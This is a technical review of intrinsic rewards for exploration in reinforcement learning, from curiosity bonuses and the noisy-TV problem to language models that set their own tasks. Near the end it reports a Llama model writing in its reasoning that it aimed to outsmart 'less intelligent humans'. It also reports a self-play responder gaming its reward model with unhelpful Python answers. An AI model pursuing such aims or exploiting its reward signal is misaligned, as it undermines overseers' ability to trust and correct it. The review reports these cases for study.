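*Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020) supports the idea that the learning algorithm matters. DreamerV2, an agent that trains its policy inside a learned world model, used no exploration bonus and matched the score on *Montezuma's Revenge* that Taïga and colleagues had obtained with Pathak's bonus. But Pathak's was the weakest of the bonuses Taïga's group tested, and DreamerV2 needed a discount factor chosen for this game.

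### The television in the maze

An agent rewarded for surprise can keep watching coin tosses forever. Researchers call this the noisy-television problem, after a thought experiment about an agent watching a television that shows random noise. Burda and colleagues tested the idea as part of their study of 54 environments.

The first experiment used a simulated maze of nine rooms. The agent began in the room farthest from the goal and could move forward, turn left or right by 15 degrees, or do nothing. It earned one point for reaching the goal. Without curiosity, it never got there, but when it was also rewarded for prediction errors, it typically learned to reach the goal every time.

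The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that switched it to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically. OpenAI compares the agent to a gambler at a slot machine, because it can get trapped watching a source of randomness that keeps rewarding it. With long enough training, some agents still learned to reach the goal reliably.

If the television has 16 equally likely channels, even a perfect world model can only give each a probability of 1/16, so every button press brings 4 bits of surprise. An empty corridor brings less surprise on each visit and eventually close to none. The television therefore becomes more attractive compared with everything else as the model improves.

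Pathak's representation was supposed to ignore this kind of noise, and it can when the noise is unrelated to the agent, as with the leaves. But here the agent has a remote control. To tell "change the channel" from "do nothing", the network needs information about the picture on the screen, so the representation includes it. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) describes the remote control as a weakness of this approach for the same reason.

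The problem also turned up in a game without a television. In the Atari comparison, the researchers set the games to sometimes repeat the agent's last action instead of carrying out the new one. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent rewarded for world-model errors, which scored 400, ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. It was impossible to predict whether the next step would take it across the boundary, so the error stayed high.

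OpenAI described random network distillation as immune to the problem. Its predictor receives the picture that has already appeared and only has to copy the target's output for it, so it doesn't have to guess which channel comes next. If the television shows 16 fixed pictures in random order, the predictor soon learns all 16 and the reward fades. Static is harder because every frame is new to the agent. Whether the reward fades then depends on how well the predictor generalizes to new frames of static.

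*Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) tested this in a small grid with a noisy television in one room. An agent given a novelty bonus by random network distillation spent two to four times as long in that room as an agent trained to reach a given goal. The noise raised the number of distinct states to 371, of which the agent with the bonus visited 91% and the other agent 36%. But the television did not trap the agent with the bonus, whose success rate fell by only about 11% with the noise, compared with 8% for the other agent.

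An agent rewarded by visit counts avoids the television in small grid worlds, but this method also fails if every frame of static counts as a new place. In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) still call robust exploration around such noise an open problem. They note that under many methods the agent eventually leaves the television but wastes much of its early experience on it. Their own method rewards improvement in the world model's predictions instead of prediction error, an old idea with its own difficulties.

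### Bonuses that fade or distract

Even without noise, an exploration bonus has to last long enough to lead the agent to the task's reward and then stop interfering with it.

A novelty bonus shrinks as the agent gets to know its surroundings. This is useful once the agent has found the extrinsic reward, which then makes up most of the total reward. If the bonus disappears first, the agent has no reward to learn from. Burda and colleagues describe the bonuses as stepping-stones that the policy has to use before they vanish.

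A bonus can also vanish in places the agent has never visited. This could happen if the predictor learned to copy the target everywhere, though a test with digits by Burda and colleagues suggested that ordinary training does not go that far. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) later reported, however, that the signal fades as the predictor adapts. It also reported that random network distillation responds to large changes in a scene but hardly to small ones, even though a small change, such as a missing key, may be the one that matters.

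*Mitigating Overgeneralization in RND via Spectral Target Design* (2026) traces the fading of the novelty reward to the target network. If the target's output changes only gradually between states, a predictor that has learned it in one region will also be nearly right in the next, so the unexplored region looks familiar. The paper proposes a target whose output varies on a finer, adjustable scale. This target distinguished new states from old ones better and improved the agents' performance.

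A similar fault occurs when the agent sees only part of its surroundings. Ramesh, Kirsch and colleagues point out in *Exploring through Random Curiosity with General Value Functions* that intrinsic rewards can then run out too early. For instance, if two corridors look the same, exploring one can use up the bonus for the other.

The opposite fault is a bonus that persists. Caron and colleagues explain in their paper on Bayesian exploration that adding any bonus changes the problem the agent is solving. If the bonus never fades, the best policy for the new problem may be a bad one for the task. Suppose an exit gives 1 point and ends the game, while a noisy television gives a weighted bonus of 0.02 per step. With a discount factor of 0.99, watching it forever is worth 0.02/(1 − 0.99) = 2 points. An agent that maximises its expected return should stay in front of the television, so more training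 won't fix its behaviour.

Cutting β to a quarter lowers the value of watching to 0.5, which makes leaving the better choice. But it also cuts the reward for entering new rooms, which the agent may need in order to find the exit. One compromise is to start with a large β and reduce it during training.

Burda and colleagues found that once their agent had collected all the points it could reliably get in *Montezuma's Revenge*, it often began to put itself in danger, jumping back and forth over a moving skull or stepping between laser gates. They suspect that such moments stayed novel because they are hard to reach and therefore rare in the agent's experience. The behaviour earned no points and risked a life each time.

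### Where researchers use these bonuses now

In work from 2025 and 2026, these bonuses mostly appear as part of a larger method or as a baseline. *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic* (2025) adds random network distillation to an agent that must learn without having its body periodically reset to a starting position, so it can't rely on those resets to get out of unproductive situations.

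In *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators*, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026) combine a count bonus with a penalty for unpredictable outcomes. The bonus dominates while a region is new, so the agent explores, and once the region is familiar, the penalty steers the agent towards more predictable outcomes. They tested this on two 10×10 grids, one with randomly moving butterflies to catch and one with a maze, and left detailed comparisons with other methods for future work.

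*Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) keeps prediction error as the reward but subtracts an estimate of the part that training cannot remove. A second network learns this estimate alongside the world model. In a grid that mixed predictable and random squares, agents with this reward trained more accurate world models than agents rewarded using raw prediction error, visit counts or random network distillation. The grid is deliberately simple, so the result is weak evidence of how the method would perform on video.

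*LLM-Driven Intrinsic Motivation for Sparse Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Quadros, Silva and Alves, 2025) combines a novelty bonus with ratings from a language model. The agent had to pick up a key, open a door and reach a square in a small world, and the language model rated from 0 to 10 how much each new situation helped with that goal. The paper reports that the combination clearly beat the novelty bonus alone, but the results, from only three runs of each, don't support that. With novelty alone, one run did very well, one did moderately well and one failed. With the language model added, two did moderately well and one failed. Because the rating refers to the set task, it is closer to an extrinsic reward than an intrinsic one by the usual engineering test.

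Random network distillation can also discourage exploration. *From Novelty to Imitation* (2025) trains the predictor on recordings of an expert and then rewards a new policy when the predictor's error is low, so the policy learns to stay close to what the expert did. The error is calculated the same way as in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where a large error increased the reward.

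## Rewards for learning, information and control

An agent rewarded for prediction error gets the most reward where its world model is worst, even if the model can never improve there. Rewarding improvement instead should solve this, because the agent then gets no reward for watching a noisy television it has nothing left to learn from, although improvement is harder to measure than error.

### Improvement instead of error

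The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber worked on both kinds of reward. In a short history of the idea, he dates the reward for a predictor's errors to 1990 and the reward for its improvements to 1991. The later reward fits the observation that babies and scientists lose interest both in what they can already predict and in what stays unpredictable despite some effort.

*Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (Schmidhuber, 1991) described a system of four networks that earned reward when its predictions became more reliable. In an artificial environment with random outcomes, it could do better than earlier systems, which gathered training data by methods such as random search.

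Learning progress is the improvement in a model's predictions, or in an agent's success, over recent experience. One way to measure it compares the model before and after it trains on an observation:

learning progress = log₂ p(after) − log₂ p(before)

The model assigns both probabilities to the latest observation. If training raises the probability from 1/4 to 1/2, the agent receives a reward of 1 bit.

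*Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008) extends the idea from prediction to compression. An efficient code uses about −log₂(p) bits for an outcome of probability p, so data that a model predicts well take up little space. For example, a learner needs 1,000 bits to store a record of 1,000 binary digits that alternate between 0 and 1 if it hasn't noticed the pattern. Once it has, it can store a rule of perhaps 30 bits instead, and its reward is the 970 bits saved. The learner gets this reward only once, and it gets none for a record of coin tosses, because no rule shortens it.

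Schmidhuber uses this principle to explain the behaviour of infants, mathematicians, composers and comedians. Each explanation needs its own evidence, but the principle could be useful for training machines even if some of them are wrong.

Schmidhuber (2010) recounts that a 1995 version rewarded the agent according to relative entropy, a measure of how much its beliefs had changed. This reward is close to information gain, the expected reduction in uncertainty about how the world works.

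### Two coins

Two coins can illustrate the difference between surprise and information gain. An agent knows that the first coin is fair and that the second has either two heads or two tails, with equal probability.

| | Surprise, fair coin | Information gain, fair coin | Surprise, trick coin | Information gain, trick coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First toss | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Second toss | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
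| Total after 100 tosses | 100 bits | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |

An agent rewarded for surprise should keep tossing the fair coin forever, because the outcome stays unpredictable, while an agent rewarded for information gain should toss the trick coin once and then move on, because further tosses would teach it nothing new.

The zeros for the fair coin depend on the agent already knowing that it is fair. If the agent thinks every possible bias is equally likely, the first toss brings 0.28 bits of information gain, and later tosses bring less and less as the agent learns the bias.

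Learning progress should treat the coins in the same way, but a real network can distort the measurement. Suppose a network gives heads a probability of 50%, the coin lands heads, and training raises that probability too far, to 55%. The network now predicts that toss better, which earns a reward of 0.14 bits. The next toss is tails, and training raises the probability of tails from 45% back to 50%, which earns another 0.15 bits. The network has received 0.29 bits of reward, but its prediction is the same as before the two tosses.

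### A robot that compared like with like

Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007), in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, warned that measuring learning by comparing a learner's error just before and just after a single experience is sensitive to chance. Averaging the error over time smooths out these fluctuations, but it can reward a robot with several activities for switching between them. Suppose the robot's average error is 0.8 when it tries to grip objects and 0.2 when it watches a light. Switching from gripping to watching lowers its error by 0.6, so it can earn reward by going back and forth without learning anything.

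Their robot therefore compared its errors only within similar situations, which it had to group for itself. It stored every experience as a list of numbers for what it sensed, what it did and what it sensed next. At first, all experiences belonged to one region. When a region held too many, the program split it in two at some value of one sensor or motor setting, choosing the split that made the outcomes within each half as alike as possible. Each region had its own predictor and its own list of past errors:

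learning progress = earlier average error − recent average error

Each average covered about 25 predictions, and the two averages were about 15 predictions apart. To choose an action, the robot listed some candidates, looked up which region each belonged to, and took the one whose region had shown the most progress. It also took some actions at random, which kept adding experiences to the neglected regions.

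The method is simpler than those used by most of the agents described so far. Each predictor made its predictions by looking up the most similar stored experiences, though a neural network could have filled this role. The robot considered only the progress it expected from its next action, because the researchers left out planning to make the effects of the reward easier to see.

They first tested it on a simulated two-wheeled robot that could make sounds and had to predict its distance from a toy. Sounds in one frequency range made the toy move at random. Sounds in another made it jump to the robot, so the distance was always about zero and easy to predict. Sounds in a third left the toy still, so the distance depended on how the robot set its wheels. The program was given no information that frequency mattered, but it made its first split at a frequency that separated the easy sounds from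 most of the others.

After about 250 random actions, the robot concentrated on the sounds that made the toy jump to it. Once it could predict the result, it moved on to the sounds that made the toy stand still. It rarely made the sounds that set the toy moving at random. A robot that acted at random learned faster at first because it spent no extra time on the easy sounds. But over 100 repetitions, the robot that followed learning progress mastered the third range about 2.6 times as fast.

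The second experiment put a Sony AIBO, a robot dog, on a baby's play mat. It could turn its head, bite and bash, but it couldn't walk. One toy was suitable for biting and another for bashing. Three yes-or-no sensors registered whether the robot saw a toy, had something in its mouth, or had something swinging in front of it. In a run that Oudeyer and colleagues describe in detail, its behaviour passed through these stages:

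1. It mixed all its actions at random.
2. It stopped biting and bashing and only moved its head.
3. It bit in all directions, without turning towards the toy it could bite.
4. It bashed in the same undirected way.
5. It looked around the edges of one toy, which went in and out of view.
6. It turned towards the toy it could bite and often succeeded in biting it.
7. It turned towards the other toy and often succeeded in bashing it.

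A run with the real robot took most of a day, so the researchers recorded several thousand of its actions, built a simulation from them and ran the simulation 200 times. In 34% of the runs, looking came first, undirected biting came before successful biting, and undirected bashing came before successful bashing. Every run included a period of repeated successful biting, and 78% included one of repeated successful bashing.

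The robot's design favoured the order of the stages, although nobody programmed that order. Looking had two adjustable settings, biting had three and bashing four, so the skills were arranged from simple to complex. People had also made the skills learnable by giving the toys visual tags that the robot could easily detect and by having everything return to its resting position after each action. Learning progress guided the robot through these skills, and in about two thirds of the runs it didn't follow the full sequence.

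This kind of reward generally leads a learner to start with the easiest material, because easy material brings quick progress. Luciw, Kompella and colleagues (2013), in *An intrinsic value system for developing multiple invariant representations*, applied it to a humanoid robot, the iCub, which learned representations directly from video. The robot stayed in one situation while its representation was improving. When the error became low, the program froze that representation, stored it and let the robot move on. The robot usually learned the representations in order from easiest to hardest to learn. Here too, a designer had to define the situations the robot could choose between.

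### An agent that predicts its own errors

A robot can act on its errors more flexibly if a network predicts them in advance. In *Learning to Play With Intrinsically-Motivated, Self-Aware Agents*, Haber, Mrowca and colleagues (2018) put an agent in a simulated room 10 metres square, with one or two simple objects such as cones and cylinders. The agent, a sphere with a camera, could move, turn, and push or twist any object in view and within two metres.

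Its world model had a task that Pathak and colleagues had also used: infer which action the agent took from the images before and after it. A second network, the self-model, received the current view and a possible action and predicted how large the world model's errors would be over the next several steps. The agent then favoured actions with large predicted errors:

probability of an action ∝ exp(β × predicted error)

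A larger β makes the agent favour those actions more strongly. The "self-awareness" in the paper's title refers to the self-model, which predicts the world model's errors.

At first the agent moved mostly at random, and the world model's error fell as it learned how the view changes when the agent turns or moves. The error then rose because the agent had begun to seek out objects, whose movements were harder to work out. When the room held two objects and the self-model looked 40 steps ahead, the agent later brought the objects together and played with both. It did not do this when the self-model looked only five steps ahead.

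Haber and colleagues compared this agent with one that had the same kind of world model but acted at random:

| Measure | Random actions | Actions chosen for predicted error |
|---|---|---|
| Share of frames with an object to play with | 0.4% | 61.1% |
| Inferring the agent's forward motion, no object within reach | 96.0% | 95.3% |
| Inferring the force applied to an object | 42.1% | 51.1% |
| Recognising which of 16 shapes is in view | 12.3% | 28.5% |

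For the last test, the researchers trained a simple classifier with labels on the agents' frozen representations. The representation learned from the curious agent's data was clearly more useful, partly because a random agent hardly ever came near an object and so had very little chance to learn about them. The curious agent's representation still contained almost as much information about its own movement as the random agent's did.

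The agent still sought error rather than improvement, so it could in principle get stuck. For example, if it presses an object straight into the floor, the object stays still however hard it presses, so no network can infer the force from the images. Haber and colleagues said it was unclear whether a version that made predictions in a learned representation fully solved such problems, and they suggested adding learning progress to the reward.

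### Disagreement among several models

Another approach trains several world models and rewards the agent where their predictions differ. Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, used five models, each with different starting weights and a different random sample of the agent's experience. The reward is the variance of their predictions:

r_int = average over the models of ‖f_i − f̄‖²

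Here f_i is the prediction of one model and f̄ is the average prediction of all five. If the models predict 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 for some quantity in a new room, the average is 6 and the reward is 8. Once all five have learned to predict the correct value, 7, the reward is zero.

The reward for disagreement among the five models should also fade in front of a noisy television. Suppose the screen shows a random whole number from 1 to 16 at each step. The mean, 8.5, is the prediction with the smallest average squared error, so with enough data all five models will predict 8.5 and stop disagreeing. A reward for squared prediction error would stay at about 21 per step on average, because the numbers keep varying around 8.5.

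The same argument applies to outcomes that are not random but are too hard for the models to predict. Pathak and colleagues give the example of a robot arm handling a bunch of keys. The keys obey the laws of physics, but it is extremely difficult to predict where each one will land, so an agent rewarded for prediction error could keep shaking them. If the models all converge on the same rough prediction, the disagreement reward fades. However, five models of the same design can all make the same mistake, so their agreement doesn't prove that they are right, and the reward then gives the agent no reason to investigate.

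In Atari games with little randomness, disagreement did as well as or slightly better than prediction error in most cases, so little is lost by using it where noise is not a problem. Rewarding the variance of the models' errors instead of their predictions worked much worse. Two models can make different predictions that are equally wrong, and this variant then gives no reward.

Disagreement also has the practical advantage that a program can compute it from the predictions alone, before the agent acts, whereas prediction error is known only afterward. The program can then use backpropagation to find how a small change in the action would change the reward, and adjust the policy directly. The researchers used this on a real robot arm, which learned to interact with objects from scratch. They showed results only for short sequences of actions, since errors build up when world models predict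 many steps ahead.

### How surprise and information gain are related

Elmoznino and colleagues, who trained networks to choose measurements and Mastermind guesses, also proved how these rewards are related. For a learner that updates its beliefs correctly:

expected surprise = information gain + irreducible noise

The noise term is the uncertainty that would remain if the agent knew exactly how its environment worked. The fair coin has no information gain and 1 bit of noise, while the first toss of the trick coin has 1 bit of information gain and no noise. The strawberry that one model rated 90% likely to be ripe and the other 10% has 0.53 bits of information gain and 0.47 bits of noise. Once the learner knows which model is right, the information gain is zero, but the noise remains.

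To reward information gain alone, a program has to separate the two terms, and it can rarely calculate the gain exactly outside small problems. Learning progress is a common substitute, but measuring it usually means retraining a world model repeatedly. Elmoznino and colleagues therefore asked whether an in-context learner, which in their experiments was a frozen network that predicted new results from earlier ones, could replace the retraining. Comparing the network's predictions with and without an observation in its input requires no training.

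Their main theorem is that no reward calculated from a finite number of an in-context learner's predictions equals information gain in every environment. They proved this by constructing pairs of environments in which any given reward of this kind has the same average value but the true information gain differs.

An observation can improve an agent's later predictions without teaching it anything about how the world works. For example, a robot that knows the plan of a house perfectly has just slid across a slippery floor and could be in the kitchen or the hall. If it sees a stove, it knows where it is and can predict its next view much better. It would earn a reward for better predictions, even though it has learned nothing about the house.

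The difficulty disappears when the outcome of an action doesn't depend on the current state. This is true of many experiments. In Mastermind, the answer to a guess depends on the hidden code and the guess, whatever the player guessed before. For such problems, the researchers found an approximation on each side of the true value:

- One reward adds up how much an observation improves all later predictions. On average it is never higher than the information gain, because later observations might have taught the same thing anyway. It approaches the true value as the number of later observations grows.
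- The other reward measures how much better the learner would predict the same observation a second time. On average it is never lower than the information gain. The gap closes as the learner approaches certainty, but by then there is little information left to gain.

Unlike policies trained with these two rewards, policies trained to seek surprise did well only when there was no noise. They played ordinary Mastermind almost optimally. But they did worse than random guessing when the researchers picked one colour in each game and changed every peg of that colour to a random colour before the player received an answer. When these policies measured an unknown surface, their reward rose during training while their knowledge of the surface fell.

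The proofs assume a learner that updates its beliefs perfectly, which large language models often don't do. A learner trained on randomly chosen actions may also predict less accurately when a skilled policy chooses the actions. The researchers tested only the easier kind of problem, where the theory predicts success. Moving a robot through a building is not one of these easier problems, because the result of each step depends on where the robot already is.

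### Control and distinct behaviours

An agent can also earn reward for how much it could do, whether or not it has anything to learn. Empowerment is the amount of influence an agent's actions can have on what it will later observe, measured in bits:

empowerment = max I(actions; later observation)

I is the information that the later observation gives about the agent's actions, and the maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose those actions. An agent at a crossroads with four exits to different places has an empowerment of log₂ 4 = 2 bits if it looks one step ahead. In a cell where every move leaves it in the same place, its empowerment is zero. It is also zero on ice so slippery that every move sends the agent to a random neighbouring square, because the outcomes, though varied, don't depend on what the agent does.

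An agent rewarded for empowerment therefore gains nothing from pure noise, but the reward doesn't fade as the agent learns. A remote control that can select any of 16 television channels provides 4 bits of empowerment however long the agent has used it.

Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025), in *From Curiosity to Competence*, compared empowerment with information gain in a grid world with walls, slippery ice and deadly lava. The agent began in a corner and had to pass through a narrow gap beside the lava to reach the rest of the grid. With empowerment as its only reward, a simple agent stayed where it started and never died. With information gain, it discovered the most squares but often slid from the ice into the lava. Information gain on the ice should fade once the agent learns the odds of slipping, but learning them takes repeated dangerous visits.

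An agent rewarded with the sum of the two struck a better balance, exploring most of the grid and discovering more squares per death. The advantage was smaller when the agent had to learn its own representation from images, using a world model from the Dreamer family. An empowered agent of that kind explored its starting room but didn't get through the gap.

A related method rewards the agent for developing behaviours that are easy to tell apart. Its name is DIAYN, from the title of a 2019 paper by Eysenbach and colleagues, *Diversity Is All You Need*. At the start of each run, the program draws a skill number at random and gives it to the policy, which can act differently for each number. A second network then tries to guess the number from the states that the agent reaches. The main part of the reward depends on how well it guesses:

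r_int = log₂ q(skill | state) − log₂ p(skill)

Here q is the probability that the second network gives to the correct number, and p is the probability of drawing that number.

Suppose an agent in an empty square room has four equally likely skills. If all four leave it in the middle, the second network can do no better than chance, so q is 1/4 and the reward is zero. If each skill takes the agent to a different corner, q is 1 and the reward is log₂ 1 − log₂ (1/4) = 2 bits. The agent is not told that corners exist or which skill belongs in which. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) describes a second part of the reward, which favours varied actions within each skill.

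The reward doesn't require the behaviours to be useful. Four skills that stop at slightly different distances from the same wall could also earn 2 bits, provided the second network can distinguish them.

### The alarm and the display

An agent that maximises its reward perfectly may still miss the most informative action. Viteri and colleagues show this with an imaginary machine whose alarm either rings once, after an unknown delay, or never rings. When the machine starts, the agent must choose permanently between two modes. Inspection reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, and then the display goes dark. Play keeps the display on but does not reveal this. The agent can hear the alarm in both modes.

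The display keeps changing, but the agent has nothing to learn from it. The digit depends on which button the agent presses, the colour is as random as a coin toss, and the agent knows this rule from the start.

To compare the two choices, Viteri and colleagues ask whether an agent could use its own record to reproduce what the other agent would have recorded. An inspecting agent can. It hears the same alarm, and it can make up the display's output by tossing a coin for the colours, since it knows the rule. A playing agent can't reproduce the inspector's answer. However long the alarm has been silent, it might still ring later. Inspection is therefore strictly more informative, but several intrinsic rewards favour play:

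| Reward | What the agent earns in play mode | Best choice | When this holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count bonus | Bonuses for a greater variety of observations | Play | Total over any fixed run of 64 steps or more |
| Surprise | Reward for colours that stay unpredictable | Play | Any discount factor below 1 |
| Empowerment | One bit whenever it can control the next digit | Play | Any discount factor below 1, or the long-run average |
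| Information gain | The same total as inspection, but later | Inspection | Any fixed run, or any discount factor below 1 |

The count bonus in this example tallies four possible observations. After inspection, the agent sees almost nothing but zeros, so its bonuses shrink quickly. The surprise reward never runs out at the display, because the colours are random and equally likely. Those colours add nothing to empowerment, but the agent can change the digit with its buttons, and it loses that control if it inspects.

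Information gain favours inspection because inspecting reduces uncertainty sooner, and later rewards are discounted. The agent begins with a probability of 1/2 that the alarm will never ring, 1/4 that it will ring at the first opportunity, 1/8 at the second, and so on, which amounts to 2 bits of uncertainty. Inspection removes 1 bit at once, and listening removes the other on average. An agent that plays instead has to get both bits by listening, which takes longer.

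If the agent adds up its information gain forever without a discount, the preference disappears because every policy earns a total of exactly 2 bits. Silence is also evidence, and after ten silent opportunities the probability that the alarm will still ring has dropped from 1/2 to about 0.1%. On average, the playing agent's uncertainty falls to zero.

Whether the playing agent has missed anything by then depends on the standard. Viteri and colleagues require a record to work in every possible world, including those in which the alarm rings extremely late. By that standard, an agent that skipped inspection can never do better than a coin toss. Someone who cares only about average uncertainty could say that the agent has practically learned the answer, just slowly. The two standards agree when there are finitely many possible worlds and the agent gives each some probability. Total information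 gain then always ranks a strictly more informative policy higher, even without a discount.

Other rewards also give every policy the same score when agents add them up forever. For every policy, the total count bonus is infinite and its average per step falls to zero. How a program adds up rewards can therefore matter as much as the formula for a single step.

An agent rewarded for any change in belief, rather than for information gain, may choose to learn less. In another of the paper's examples, the unknown is a row of four random bits. One choice reveals all four at once, and the other reveals three of them one at a time and never the fourth. Suppose the reward is the sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities of the 16 possible rows. Revealing all four bits at once earns 1.875, while revealing three in turn earns 1 each time, or 3 in total, so the agent prefers the second choice.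 Information gain is 4 bits for the first choice and 3 for the second.

Compression progress can fail too, though the result is narrower. In one example, a machine has two buttons. One reveals an unknown bit and the other produces a random bit, and the machine then repeats that bit forever. The two records look alike to a compressor that has no information about which button reveals the unknown bit. Viteri and colleagues prove that for any such fixed compressor, the buttons can be connected so that at least one of the best-scoring policies presses the useless one. The proof doesn't apply if the compressor has information about how the buttons are connected.

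These results concern ideal agents in small, invented environments. The researchers did not train any agents, and a real agent might try inspection during training and learn from it, whatever its final policy does. The alarm example also depends on a choice that the agent can never reverse, whereas a player of most video games can go back and look. Viteri and colleagues constructed a score that is always higher for the more informative policy, but no general algorithm can calculate it. They tested a simplified version on 22 small problems against a reward for squared changes in belief. The simplified score led to more informative policies than that reward in 18 problems and less informative ones in two, with two ties. An earlier set of tests had produced no wins.

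## Language models that set their own tasks

The agents described so far chose actions in a maze, game or room that somebody else had built. A language model can also write its own exercises and then try to solve them, since many problems in mathematics and programming fit into a few lines of text.

Developers usually train language models to reason in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. Developers then use reinforcement learning to reward it for correctly answering questions with known answers. People have to collect those questions, often tens of thousands of them. Since 2025, several systems have trained the model to invent questions as well as answer them. Other researchers have put a finished model into a simulated world, given it no task, and recorded what it did. The model receives no reward there, so whatever it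 invents has to come from its earlier training and its instructions.

### One model as proposer and solver

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a single language model in two roles. As the proposer it writes a task, and as the solver it tries to answer it. Every task involves a short computer program, an input, and the output that the program gives for that input. For example, a program might reverse a list and double each number, so that the input 1, 2, 3 gives the output 6, 4, 2. Hiding any of the three parts creates a task:

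- With the output hidden, the solver has to work out what the program will do.
- With the input hidden, it has to find an input that gives 6, 4, 2. Any input that works counts as correct.
- With the program hidden, it gets a few pairs of inputs and outputs and a short description, and has to write a program that also works on other pairs.

When the solver has to find an output or an input, a round of training goes like this:

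1. The model receives some of its earlier tasks, with a request for a different one, and writes a program and an input.
2. A code executor runs the program in the language Python. It rejects the task if the program crashes, uses software that could damage the computer, or gives different outputs on two runs.
3. The output of the run completes the task, so nobody has to write an answer.
4. The model tries to solve the task several times, and the executor checks each attempt.
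5. The training program adjusts the model's weights using rewards for both roles.

The solver earns 1 for a correct answer. The proposer earns a learnability reward, which depends on s, the share of attempts that succeed:

r = 1 − s if s is between 0 and 1

r = 0 if s is exactly 0 or 1

If the solver succeeds in 2 of 8 tries, s is 0.25 and the proposer earns 0.75. With 8 successes, the proposer earns nothing, because the model has little to learn from a task it always solves. With 0 successes, 1 − s would give the full reward of 1, but the second line sets it to 0 because otherwise the proposer could earn the most by writing impossible tasks.

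The reward is highest for the hardest tasks that the solver ever gets right, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as highest for tasks of moderate difficulty. A task solved in one of eight attempts gets a reward of 0.875, while a task solved in four of eight gets only 0.5. The reward is a substitute for learning progress, because it measures how often the model succeeds now, not how much it improves with practice.

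A low success rate can come from lucky guesses, which brings back the noisy-television problem. If a program printed a random digit, the solver would guess it about once in ten tries and never improve. The researchers required repeatable programs to make checking simple, and this rule also removes most such tasks. Some can still pass, since two runs of a program that tosses a coin agree half the time. A program that scrambles a number through hundreds of arithmetic steps would always pass, even if the solver could only guess the result.

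### Results without human questions

The main experiments used two open models with about seven billion weights each, the general version of Qwen2.5 and a version called Coder that had received extra training on programs. Training started from a single example, a program that returns its input unchanged, though Zhao and colleagues say the model could have started without it. They tested the models on three sets of programming problems and six of mathematics problems, and compared them with models trained on questions that people had collected.

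| Training | Starting version | Collected questions | Programming | Mathematics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Coder | – | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
| Absolute Zero | Coder | 0 | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |
| AceCoder-Rule | Coder | 22,000 | 60.0 | 28.5 | 44.3 |
| PRIME-Zero | Coder | 484,000 | 37.2 | 45.8 | 41.5 |
| None | General | – | 52.0 | 27.5 | 39.8 |
| Absolute Zero | General | 0 | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
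| Open-Reasoner-Zero | General | 57,000 | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |

The best Absolute Zero model had the highest average, 1.8 points above Open-Reasoner-Zero, but the two started from different versions of Qwen2.5. When both started from the general version, Absolute Zero finished 1.8 points behind. Models trained on mathematics questions also kept their lead in mathematics.

The improvement in mathematics is still notable because Absolute Zero trained only on tasks about programs. Its mathematics scores rose by 10.9 points when training started from the general version and by 15.2 when it started from Coder. Models trained on collected programming questions gained an average of 0.65 points in mathematics.

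The learnability reward contributed little to these gains. In one test with the general version, the researchers had the model propose tasks as usual but trained it only to solve them. It averaged 45.4, compared with 46.8 when training also rewarded the proposer. About 5.6 of the 7 points gained therefore came from training the model to solve its own tasks.

Larger Coder models gained more. The versions with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights improved by 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points. Meta's Llama 3.1, with 8 billion weights, improved by 3.2 points, less than the 4.5 it gained from a method that used collected questions.

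Llama also produced worrying text several times while it reasoned. In one case it gave its aim as "to outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues called this an "uh-oh moment" and concluded that such systems still need oversight, even if nobody has to write their tasks. A few such sentences don't establish that the model had a lasting aim, or that inventing tasks caused it to write them. But the reward did not discourage them, because it scored tasks and answers regardless of the reasoning in between.

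### Answers without a code executor

R-Zero, another system from 2025, invents questions that don't have to be about programs. According to Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, it starts the proposer and the solver as copies of the same pretrained model. The solver answers each question several times, and the most common answer becomes a pseudo-label, which training then treats as correct. The proposer's reward is

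r = 1 − 2 × |s − 1/2| − penalty for repeated questions

Here s is the share of answers that match the majority. The reward is highest when half of them do:

| Successes in 8 tries | Absolute Zero | R-Zero, before any penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Cannot occur |
| 1 | 0.875 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 7 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 |

R-Zero trains the solver to give the majority answer, which can be wrong. Suppose the correct answer is 15, but five out of eight answers are 12 and only three are 15. The solver is then trained to answer 12, and the majority for 12 is likely to be larger in the next vote. A code executor would have rewarded the three correct answers instead.

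*Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes Language Self-Play, a method from Meta that also covers open-ended requests, such as explaining how a Montessori classroom differs from a traditional one. One language model writes requests as the challenger and answers them as the responder. A separate network, called a reward model, scores how good each response is. The responder is rewarded for higher scores, and the challenger is rewarded more when the average score is lower.

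This rule applies even to impossible tasks. After 1,000 rounds of training, one request was for a submarine that could dive to 100 metres on a 12-litre scuba tank. After 1,500, another was for a new programming language in under 1,000 characters. In some experiments the game eventually degenerated into what the researchers call "adversarial nonsense". With one reward model, the responder learned to answer most requests in Python code, because the reward model gave such answers high scores even when they were unhelpful.

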